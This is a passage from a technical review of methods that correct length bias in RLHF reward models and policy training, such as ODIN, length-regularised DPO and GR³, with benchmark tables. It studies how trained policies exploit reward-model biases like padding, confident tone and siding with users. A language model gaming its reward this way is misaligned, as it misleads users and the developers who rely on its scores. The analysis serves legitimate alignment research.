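| GRPO | Qwen2.5 7B | 1,285 → 999 | 72.7% → 75.9% | 58.8% → 67.4% |

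The raw win rates are the most persuasive evidence. They rose in all seven rows while the answers got shorter, so the gain doesn't depend on a statistical adjustment. If GPT-4 favors longer answers, that bias would have lowered the corrected reward's win rates. GPT-4 might still have been responding only to the removal of padding, but in the third row the raw win rate rose by 3 points when the answers were only 2% shorter. That row involves choosing among eight existing answers, without any training, so it supports the second premise more than the third.

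The only ground-truth result comes from IFEval. The share of prompts on which the DPO policies followed every instruction rose by 1.6 percentage points for both models, to 19.0% and 19.6%. That is about nine of the test's 541 prompts, so either rise could be chance, though the fact that both models improved makes this somewhat less likely.

The shape of the curve may matter less than the paper's argument implies. When the team replaced the tiny network with a straight line, the controlled win rate for best-of-8 was 71.7%, compared with 72.6% for the full method and 71.4% for *ODIN*. Differences that small are within sampling error for 805 instructions.

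### New training pairs

These methods all try to separate $q$ from $b$ in existing data, where the two are entangled. New pairs can separate them by construction.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. They had found that reward models made little use of the prompt. A 1.5-billion-parameter reward model was 63.9% accurate with the real test prompts and 64.1% accurate when they replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt". Across six reward models, swapping or removing the prompts left the preferred answer unchanged in about 85% to 92% of pairs. Most of the comparisons therefore depended on something in the answers alone, probably including their length.

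Their response-conditioned version of Bradley-Terry adds two kinds of comparison to the ordinary training data. For an answer $y_c$ that the rater chose, they write a length limit that it breaks. For an answer $y_r$ that the rater rejected, they write one that it meets. The reward model then learns that

$$r(x, y_c) > r(x + \text{limit broken}, y_c), \qquad r(x + \text{limit met}, y_r) > r(x, y_r)$$

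Suppose the rater chose the padded git answer over the short one. The padded answer should then score higher for the plain question than for the same question with "Answer in 30 words or fewer" added. The short answer should score higher with that limit than without it. Each comparison scores the same answer under two prompts, so a general bias toward long answers can't help the reward model get it right. The model has to check the answer's length against the instruction. Cai and colleagues reason that a model that represents length explicitly will be less likely to confuse it with quality.

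To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite each held-out pair twice, making the preferred answer shorter in one version and longer in the other. A reward model that relied only on length would score 50%. Across six base models, uncorrected reward models scored 54% to 61%, *ODIN* 56% to 68% and the response-conditioned models 70% to 73%. This is some of the best reward-accuracy evidence for the second premise, because it tests whether the model scores the better content higher at either length. It depends on GPT-4o having preserved the content in both rewrites.

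The policy gains were smaller with PPO than with DPO. When a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained with PPO on reward models of two sizes, the correction raised its win rate against its starting model from 38.3% to 44.1% with one and from 40.3% to 49.3% with the other, still below half in both cases. Its answers were less than half as long as under the uncorrected reward. With a DPO version of the method, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 42.5% to 64.3%, and its average response length fell from 248 to 205. The same training also teaches models to obey length limits, which might be harder with a correction that suppresses all sensitivity to length.

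In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) rewrote the answers instead. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and had GPT-4o-mini produce about 945,000 variants. Some variants keep an answer's content and change its length, while others keep the length and change the content, for example by removing details or substituting other information.

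The first kind of method diagnoses length bias. When a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, the team scores versions of A shortened to about B's length and versions of B lengthened to about A's. They attribute the original preference to length if it reverses in more than half of these comparisons, which happened in 47% of pairs. They then train the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer each original answer to a version of the same length with worse content.

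The diagnosis probably overstates the bias. If A is the git answer with the warning and B is the short one, no 15-word version of A has room for the warning, so the reversal would reflect lost content. A classifier was supposed to remove variants that changed the content, but it rejected only about 1% or fewer, so either GPT-4o-mini was remarkably reliable or the filter was lenient. The training pair doesn't directly teach the reward model to penalize the warning, since neither short answer contains one. The pairs with degraded content should even help preserve the warning, because they train the reward model to detect when useful content is missing.

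The reward model's accuracy gives little sign that it learned this. On Arena votes where the preferred answer was much shorter, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, so it had stopped favouring long answers but did no better than chance. On RewardBench, all the reward models in the comparison scored between 48.6% and 50.6%. Even so, the policy trained on the corrected reward did far better than the others in the judge's comparisons with Llama 2 7B Chat.

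| Policy | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| PPO, uncorrected reward | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| PPO, *ODIN* | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| PPO, counterfactual pairs | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

The length-controlled win rate nearly doubled, but the raw rate rose by only 4 points, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the adjustment for length. Shorter answers alone don't explain the raw gain, because the *ODIN* policy's answers were of similar length and did much worse. It isn't clear how a reward model that performs at chance on RewardBench trained the best policy of the four. The reward model may have learned to recognise degraded content that RewardBench doesn't test, or it may reward something else that the judge favours. Tests on answers with checkable errors would help decide between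 these explanations.

### Removing all information about length

A correlation of zero doesn't make two quantities independent. A reward model that favoured medium-length answers and penalised both short and long ones could have a Pearson correlation of zero with length, yet a policy could still raise its score by aiming for the middle. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore replace correlation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another and is zero only if they are independent. With $P$ as the reward model's predicted preference and $b$ as the unwanted trait, such as the difference in length between the two answers, the objective is

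$$\max\; I(P;\, x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\, I(P;\, b)$$

Nobody can compute either term exactly, so the method uses bounds. Minimising the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss raises a lower bound on the first term. For the second, the team trains a small network $g$ to guess $b$ from $H$, the reward model's internal representation of the pair. The penalty compares how well the network does on real pairs and on shuffled ones:

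$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log g(b \mid H)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[\log g(b \mid H)\big]$$

If $H$ contains no information about length, the network does equally well on both and the penalty is zero. Training alternates between the reward model and the guessing network. Because $b$ can be any trait that someone can label, the team also applied the method to formatting and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

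The method is stricter than *ODIN* because it acts on the whole representation, not only on the final score. This could also remove content. For example, information that an answer includes a warning about `--hard` helps predict which answer is longer, so the penalty discourages the reward model from recording it. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between keeping content and making the representation independent of length. The probe repair in *One Bias After Another* is milder because it removes only one direction from the representation.

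Li and colleagues tested the trained policies on GSM8K and MMLU, and on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, where a language model judges the answers. They report that performance improved across these benchmarks and that results were better than with earlier corrections. The strict approach would be most likely to do harm on tasks with known correct answers, so a gain there is encouraging. That gain doesn't show whether the policy still includes unrequested warnings and other useful additions, because a maths problem has a fixed final answer.

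### Questions that call for a long answer

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object that all such corrections treat every question alike. They argue that someone who asks for an explanation "like I'm five" usually wants detail, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct reply. Removing the influence of length would therefore be a mistake for the first question.

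Their remedy starts from *ODIN*'s two heads but keeps the length head and adds a third, which reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

The weight $w(x)$ could be high for the question about moving a Subversion repository and near zero for the one about undoing a commit. The team compared this method with *ODIN* and with length-balanced data on WebGPT. GPT-4o then judged each trained policy against one trained on the uncorrected reward.

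| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when raters chose the longer answer | Errors when raters chose the shorter answer | Policy's average length | Policy's wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25 / 30 / 45% |
| *ODIN* | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28 / 41 / 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37 / 35 / 28% |

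Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third column "length-sensitive" and those in the fourth "length-neutral", and conclude that uniform corrections fail on questions that need long answers. But they sorted the pairs by which answer the rater chose and never classified the questions. If a rater picked the padded answer about undoing a git commit over the short one, that pair would count as length-sensitive. *ODIN*'s errors in the third column could therefore mean that it undervalues useful detail or that it doesn't reward padding. Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of drop with their own method and interpreted it as the reward model no longer relying on a shortcut. The preference labels aren't enough to determine which interpretation is right.

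The adaptive model's higher accuracy is ambiguous for the same reason. The figures imply that it favours the longer answer in about 60% of pairs, almost exactly as often as the raters did. It may have learned which questions need longer answers, or only the raters' average preference for them. A further test on forum questions about academia, cooking, baking and law supports the first explanation, because the model's reliance on length followed the differences between these groups more closely than *ODIN*'s did. On other datasets and base models, the adaptive method was always more accurate than *ODIN*, but in three of four cases it was slightly less accurate than an uncorrected model.

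The policy results support the same conclusion but are not conclusive. The percentages for the two kinds of prompt are all even numbers, which suggests there were only 50 prompts of each kind. With 100 prompts in total, a lead of 37 wins to 28 is barely more than one standard error. GPT-4o's verdicts were also not adjusted for length, and the adaptive policy wrote longer answers than the other two corrected policies.

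The objection is sound regardless of these numbers, because the right length differs between questions. But a weight that depends only on the prompt still can't separate useful length from padding within one question. It gives the padded git answer and the one with the warning about the same bonus, so any distinction between them has to come from the quality head.

### Evidence beyond a judge's preference

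Several of these teams also trained policies on their own versions of *ODIN*, and the results vary widely. *ODIN*'s win rates were 3 to 5 points higher than the uncorrected reward's in Cai and colleagues' PPO experiments and up to 3 points higher in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but 7 points lower in Kim and colleagues'. Some of this variation may arise because teams have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. With results this varied, a correction's success in one paper is weak evidence that it will work with another model and dataset.

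Rubric rewards avoid having to split a score into $q$ and $b$, because they reward specific content. But if a developer derives the rubric from preference data, one of its items may reward detail because raters like it. Policies trained on rubrics can also write long responses, as KMed-31B did.

For learned reward models, the strongest evidence is that a correction can shorten answers while judges still rate them well. There is weaker evidence that it improves their content. On tasks with ground-truth answers, the gains are small or consist of avoided losses, but general chat preferences contain little that would teach a model new facts or better arithmetic. Counting supported claims, or checking for the warnings and steps that a question needs, would be a fairer test of a better reward. The table lists the main results for the trained policies, compared with the uncorrected reward unless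 noted otherwise.

| Study | Judge's preference | Ground-truth tasks | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN* | Higher frontier from 210 tokens up | TruthfulQA up 0.7 to 1.0 points; BBH, DROP and MMLU nearly unchanged | Eight students preferred it, under a guideline that valued brevity |
| Huang and colleagues | Controlled win rate up 7 to 10 points | Smaller losses on the average of eight benchmarks | – |
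| Zhao and colleagues | Controlled win rate up 1 to 9 points; raw win rate also up | IFEval up 1.6 points | – |
| Cai and colleagues | Raw win rate up 6 to 22 points | Obeying length limits | – |
| Kim and colleagues | Controlled win rate up 18 points, raw win rate up 4 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | Better than earlier corrections on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench | Better than earlier corrections on GSM8K and MMLU | – |
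| Bu and colleagues | 37% wins and 28% losses | – | – |

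## Correcting for length during policy training: methods and results

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and modify the policy's training objective to reduce the reward for long answers. Studies of these methods mostly report a judge's score and an average length for each policy, and a policy can improve on these measures in two ways.

If the score stays the same and the length falls, the policy has become more concise. In the git example, replacing the padded answer with the short one saves each reader about 7 seconds but tells them nothing new. If the score rises and the length stays the same, the content has improved, as when the answer with the warning replaces the padded one. This second conclusion requires a sound judge, because one who likes bold text or a confident tone could produce the same numbers. Saving words benefits readers, but the third premise requires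 better content.

### The same price for every token

The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each of an answer's $\ell$ tokens:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\ell$$

A fixed penalty per word has the same effect as correcting the reward model's scores with a straight line, except that the developer chooses the slope instead of estimating it. In the git example, 30 words of padding add 0.5 to the invented score, and a 30-word warning adds 0.6. The penalty must be between 0.0167 and 0.02 per word to rank the short answer above the padded one but below the one with the warning. The right range could be entirely different for the next prompt.

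A fixed penalty also lets the policy earn reward without answering well, since cutting 30 words raises the reward by the same amount whether the answer is useless or good. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried several values of $\lambda$ in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. Each time, the answers quickly got shorter and the task reward suffered. Singhal and colleagues had a similar problem with their length penalty.

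*LACONIC* (2026) adjusts the length penalty during training to steer the average response length towards a token budget set by the developer. If the policy consistently stays within the budget, the penalty drops to zero and training continues on the task reward alone, which avoids shortening answers that are already short enough. While the penalty is active, though, it still applies as much to tokens in a useful warning as to those in a greeting.

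### Length-regularised DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this by repeating the derivation of DPO with the penalty included. The policy now maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,\ell\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

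The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda\ell)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\,\ell + \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

As before, $Z(x)$ cancels when Bradley-Terry compares two answers to the same prompt. With $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ as the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, the loss is

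$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \lambda(\ell_c - \ell_r)\right)$$

The new term attributes part of the rater's choice to length, so the policy learns less from a pair if the rater chose the longer answer and more if the rater chose the shorter one. If $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the answers differ by 30 tokens, then at the start of training a pair has a weight of 0.18 if the longer answer won and 0.82 if the shorter one won, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The weight is 0.18 whether the rater chose the longer answer because of padding or because it included a warning.

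The experiments used Pythia 2.8B, a small, long outdated model, with Anthropic's dialogue data and the Reddit summaries. The answers raters chose were only slightly longer than those they rejected (80 tokens against 76 for dialogue, and 38 against 35 for summaries), but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the chosen answers. At the same $\beta$, the length penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate.

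Park and colleagues also compared policies that wrote answers of similar length, and found that regularisation raised the win rate by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. However, the ordinary DPO policies in that comparison wrote short answers only because a strong KL penalty had kept them close to the starting model. The result shows that penalising length directly is a better way to keep answers short than limiting training as a whole, but not that the content was better than ordinary DPO could achieve with longer answers.

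A longer run on the dialogue data gives better evidence that the content improved. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), and by then its answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's. The regularised policy kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so its bias probably worked against the regularised policy.

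But a judge can miss an error, as one of the paper's examples shows. The example was chosen because GPT-4 preferred the regularised policy's answer to the dataset's. A user asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul rental truck. The ordinary DPO policy's answer rambles about driver's manuals and plastic packaging. The regularised policy's answer is much shorter, but it includes a requirement that renters have at least 2.5 years of driving experience, which seems to be made up.

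The team also found that DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training data, but on the policy's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward. Balancing the lengths in the preference data may therefore not be enough, because the bias can appear on answers unlike those in the data.

### Discounting the end of the longer answer

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, changed how DPO calculates an answer's probability. The log probability of an answer is a sum with one term for each token, so the longer answer in a pair contributes more terms. If the shorter answer has $m$ tokens, the method gives a lower weight $w$ to every term after the $m$th:

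$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_i + w \sum_{i=m+1}^{\ell} \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the prompt and the earlier tokens. With $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, and with $w = 0$ the rest of the longer answer doesn't count.

The team's theoretical argument for the method is less convincing than the method's results. They show that the DPO loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely answer, which is usually the longer one. But training changes these probabilities through their logarithms, and the loss is equally sensitive to the two log probabilities. A more plausible source of the length bias is that a longer answer's log probability is a sum of more terms.

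The discount depends on where words come in the answer, which can be a poor guide to their usefulness. The git answer with the warning begins with the same 15 words as the short answer, so the two differ only in the discounted part. With $w = 0$, a rater's preference for the warning would have no effect on the policy. In the padded answer, the greeting comes first and keeps its full weight, while the command comes after 23 words and is discounted.

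Liu and colleagues report that their method made answers 10–40% shorter than ordinary DPO did. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for the three models that were already instruction-tuned, with average token counts in brackets.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Length-regularised DPO | Length desensitisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 23.5% (452) | 25.5% (487) | 26.3% (461) | 28.2% (449) |
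| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% (326) | 40.2% (393) | 41.1% (318) | 44.0% (308) |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 34.1% (373) | 35.6% (437) | 38.9% (365) | 40.9% (356) |

Length desensitisation had the highest win rate for all three models, and its answers were slightly shorter than before training. But the team tried ten values of $w$ for each model and only one penalty for length-regularised DPO, so the larger search may explain part of length desensitisation's lead over length-regularised DPO. The best values of $w$ were between 0.3 and 0.6. For Llama 3, performance fell when $w$ was lower, which suggests that the later parts of long answers contain something that raises the judge's ratings.

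Arena-Hard's raw win rates are not adjusted for length. Compared with ordinary DPO, they barely changed for Llama 2 (10.2% to 10.1%) and Llama 3 (27.6% to 28.0%), while answers were 9% and 13% shorter. For Qwen2, the win rate rose from 23.4% to 31.2% with answers 10% shorter, which suggests that their content also improved.

### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting

The method that Li and colleagues proposed in place of a fixed penalty is group relative reward rescaling, or GR³. It works with GRPO, and multiplies each answer's reward by a factor that falls with length:

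$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer with a reward near zero gains almost nothing from being shorter, so the policy can't make up for poor quality with brevity. The method compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so instructions for moving a repository aren't penalized for being longer than an answer about undoing a commit.

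For chat, the team set $\alpha$ to just 0.00133. Doubling an answer from the group's average length then costs about 0.13% of its reward. Such a small penalty can work because the team first converts the reward model's score into a number between 0 and 1, by comparing it with the score of a reference answer:

$$R(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Suppose padding doubles an answer's length and adds one point to its raw score. If the answer was level with the reference, the padding raises $R$ from 0.50 to 0.73, far more than the penalty. If the answer was already 7 points ahead, the padding raises $R$ by only about 0.0006, less than the 0.0013 penalty. This may explain why answers got longer early in training and then shorter again. A useful addition, such as a warning, must also raise the score enough to outweigh its length penalty. If the reward model scores the warning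 and the padding alike, GR³ can't distinguish them.

The team trained two Qwen3 models with hidden reasoning switched off, so the token counts below cover only text the user sees. The Arena-Hard-Auto scores have no length adjustment, while the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates. Average token counts are in brackets.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
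| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| | Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| | GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| | Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| | GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, GR³ raised Qwen3-8B's score by 15.6 points and its average response length by only 7 tokens. Greater length can't explain that gain, so either the content improved or the policy learned some other trait that the judge scores highly. GR³ differs from ordinary GRPO mainly in length, since its answers are roughly half as long and the scores are within about 2 points. Most of the doubling in length under ordinary GRPO therefore wasn't needed to reach a similar score.

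The 4B model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 after ordinary GRPO, but the drop may be partly due to the adjustment. The model's answers had become almost three times as long, so the adjustment had to predict how they would score at a length the policy may rarely have produced.

GR³ can still discourage good answers. Li and colleagues prove that when nearly all the answers in a group have the highest reward, some of the longer ones must get a negative advantage, however small $\alpha$ is. They drop groups in which every answer has the maximum reward and choose $\alpha$ so that a top-scoring answer of average length usually keeps a positive advantage. An unusually long answer can still get a negative advantage, even if it is longer only because it includes a warning.

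### Letting quality set the direction

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how often GR³ reverses the direction of an update by applying it to stored groups of answers with $\alpha$ set to 0.3. The sign of the advantage flipped for 5% of answers scored by a reward model, 12% of those scored by a language-model judge and 19% of those scored against a rubric. When they reduced the same scores to pass or fail, fewer than 1% flipped. Graded scores are often close to the group's average, so a small adjustment for length can move an answer from one side of the average to the other.

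Their own method, published in September 2026, first computes each answer's advantage $A_i$ from quality alone. It then looks only at the answers with positive advantages, finds their average length $L$, and gives a bonus to those shorter than $L$:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \kappa\,h_i, \qquad h_i = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{2(L-\ell_i)}{L}\right)$$

For all other answers, $h_i$ is zero. The bonus therefore can't turn a negative advantage positive, and a long answer that scored well keeps its full advantage. With the team's main settings, the strength of the bonus is

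$$\kappa = 0.6\,s - 0.3\,s_+$$

where $s$ is the gap between the group's highest reward and its 25th percentile, and $s_+$ is the gap between the best and worst of the favoured answers. The bonus is larger when the favoured answers are about equally good.

Suppose a group contains the short git answer (scoring 1.0), the wrong one (1.1), the one with the warning (1.6) and a new 27-word answer (1.5) that shortens the warning to "Avoid `--hard`, which also deletes those changes and any other uncommitted edits." The average score is 1.3. This method was tested without dividing by the standard deviation, so the longer answer with the warning has an advantage of +0.3 and the new one has +0.2. These two answers average 36 words. The 27-word answer gets a bonus of about 0.14, which puts it slightly ahead of the longer one, so the policy learns to give the warning in fewer words.

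In the original group of four, however, only the padded answer and the one with the warning have positive advantages. Both have 45 words, so neither gets a bonus, and the update still encourages the padded answer and discourages the short one. The method uses the reward model's scores to determine which answers are good, so it can't correct a reward model that scores padding too highly. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing a poorly specified quality reward as a separate problem.

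The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 13,000 open-ended prompts and compared their method with quality-only training, GR³, and GRLC, an NVIDIA method that adds length adjustments to the reward. They chose settings so that models trained with the three length-control methods (theirs, GR³ and GRLC) produced about the same number of tokens. GPT-4.1 judged the models' answers on two parts of Arena-Hard-v2.

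| Training | Tokens, hard prompts | Hard prompts, raw | Hard prompts, length-controlled | Creative writing, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6,823 | 15.63 | 15.03 | 18.93 |
| Quality only | 7,149 | 21.03 | 16.60 | 46.20 |
| GR³ | 5,296 | 17.07 | 14.07 | 44.47 |
| GRLC | 5,447 | 20.13 | 16.93 | 41.17 |
| Quality sets direction | 5,379 | 20.40 | 17.30 | 48.33 |

On hard prompts, the new method's controlled score of 17.30 is slightly above the 16.60 for quality-only training, but the difference is within sampling error, and the team doesn't treat it as significant. The method's benefit here is therefore that it uses about 25% fewer tokens. It is unclear how much of that reduction a reader would notice, because the token counts include hidden reasoning.

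The comparison with the other length-control methods is a better test of content, since all three policies wrote answers of about the same length. In direct comparisons, where 50 is a tie, the new method scored 58.7 against GR³ and 55.1 against GRLC on hard prompts, and 65.9 and 70.1 on creative writing. It won in each of three training runs, and a second judge ranked the methods in the same order. These results show that the new method loses less quality than GR³ and GRLC when it shortens answers, but not that removing length bias makes answers better than quality-only training does.

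GR³ did much worse here than in its own paper, and its controlled score on hard prompts was lower than the untrained model's. In the new study, training made its answers much shorter than they had been originally, while in the original chat experiments they stayed the same length or grew longer. The new study also used an $\alpha$ more than 200 times larger, though the values are hard to compare because the two teams calculated advantages differently. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, GR³ kept 94% of the average gain from quality-only training and saved 17% of the tokens. How much a developer tries to shorten answers may matter as much as the choice of method.

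### Ground-truth tasks and human raters

None of the four studies with detailed results above used human raters to compare the trained policies' answers. The evidence that doesn't depend on a language-model judge comes from ground-truth tasks.

Liu and colleagues tested length desensitisation on six models with eight benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. Average scores were 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than with ordinary DPO. The clearest gain was on ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction, where Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 55.2% before training, 56.1% after ordinary DPO and 58.7% after length desensitisation. In one question, Anne is cold and cold people are furry, and the model must decide whether Anne is furry. The ordinary DPO policy reached the right conclusion in its first step, but went on for 231 tokens and ended by saying that the answer could not be determined. The desensitised policy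 answered correctly in 43 tokens. In cases like this, the shorter answer is better because the extra steps introduce the error.

But the gains weren't consistent. The same Llama model's score on MMLU fell from 69.4% before training to 67.8%, about the same as with ordinary DPO. The base version of Llama 3's score on ProofWriter fell from 52.8% to 51.4%, although ordinary DPO lowered it further, to 48.9%.

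Li and colleagues tested GR³ on maths and code using separate models, which were rewarded for correct answers. The larger maths model scored 60.1% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 57.1% for ordinary GRPO. The larger code model scored 41.6% on a coding benchmark, compared with 42.4% for ordinary GRPO. Most of what such models write is reasoning that the user needn't read, and there was no biased reward model to correct. These results are therefore little evidence of whether the chat policies' answers became more accurate.

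Weng and colleagues provide the most informative ground-truth result. They used IFBench, which checks with a program whether answers follow instructions. They trained Qwen3-4B with three kinds of quality reward and the larger GLM-4.7-Flash with one.

| Model and reward | Before training | Quality only | Quality sets direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward model | 29.2% | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, rubric | 29.2% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
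| Qwen3-4B, language-model judge | 29.2% | 32.9% | 32.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, reward model | 53.0% | 40.1% | 39.0% |

Quality-only training raised GLM-4.7-Flash's raw judge score on hard prompts from 28.3 to 60.2, but lowered the model's score on following checkable instructions by 13 points. Adding the length bonus barely changed either result. For Qwen3-4B, replacing the reward model with a rubric raised the IFBench score by about 6 points, while the length bonus never changed it by more than 1. A developer who wants better instruction following would therefore gain more here from choosing a better quality reward than from correcting for length.

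## How a correction can overshoot or shift the bias to another trait

In most studies so far, correcting for length left scores on ground-truth tasks about the same, but it can also lower them. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes one way this could happen: when a developer removes the reward for length, training can exploit another trait correlated with length, such as a confident tone. This is the strongest objection to the third premise because the answers get shorter, as intended, while their content gets worse.

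### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general chat prompts. The reward was the Skywork-Llama-8B score minus a penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens. They trained four policies, each with a different random seed, at each of three values of $\lambda$ (0, 4 and 8). At $\lambda = 8$, cutting 34 tokens from an answer reduces the penalty by 2.7 points.

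The team then gave the policies 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, a policy had to write its own answer and state the probability that it was correct. In a third test, a user questioned the policy's answers, and the team counted how often the policy replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda$ = 4 | $\lambda$ = 8 |
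|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens in chat answers | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

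With the strongest penalty, answers were 17% shorter than with no penalty, and TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower, at 0.41. Training without the penalty caused no such drop, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain it. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 95% interval around 0.41 is wide (0.29 to 0.52), but the whole interval is below the one for the unpenalised policies (0.53 to 0.58).

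Calibration error, the gap between a policy's stated confidence and its accuracy, rose mainly because the policies were wrong more often. The difference between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy.

MMLU accuracy didn't fall, so a developer who tested only multiple-choice knowledge would have missed the damage. The unchanged MMLU scores in *ODIN* are therefore less reassuring than they seemed.

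The milder penalty did no clear harm. It brought answers back to 188 tokens, close to the starting model's 192, and the interval for TriviaQA accuracy (0.47 to 0.57) includes the original 0.56. The team suspects that four seeds were too few to detect a real effect. Training also capped answers at 256 tokens, which left little growth to correct. Clear damage appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length.

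### Hedges cost words

According to the team, confidence is higher because a length penalty discourages hedging. A model that is unsure may add qualifications, which make its answer longer. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, which lower the score by 0.7 points when $\lambda$ is 8.

Reward models already score hedged answers lower. When *One Bias After Another* put those same words in front of correct answers, the accuracy of its five reward models in picking the correct answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. One of the five was Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model in this experiment, so a policy that drops a hedge could get both a higher score and a smaller penalty. In the git example, "This assumes you haven't shared the commit yet" is useful to the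 reader but would probably lower the reward in both ways.

However, the team did not check whether Skywork-Llama-8B scored the policies' answers higher for being confident. They suggest testing whether its scores rise with stated confidence among answers to the same prompt, after controlling for length. Without that test, the rise in confidence fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

Removing hedges also explains the loss of accuracy less well than the gain in confidence, since deleting "I'm not entirely sure" doesn't make a right answer wrong. The policies may have learned to answer before working through what they knew. They may also have declined more questions, and a grader comparing replies with the known answers would mark those refusals as wrong. The team considers refusals an unlikely cause but didn't count them.

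Length is correlated with sycophancy too. The team analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post used, other users had blamed the poster. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the post. This may be because telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than agreeing with them. When the team instead measured sycophancy by each model's verdict on a separate yes-or-no question, they found no reliable association with the length of its response.

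A length penalty could therefore favour responses that side with the user. The training experiment found no clear change in sycophancy, but it measured a different behaviour, whether a policy gives in when questioned. The starting model also gave in so often that there may have been little room for an increase.

### A worked example

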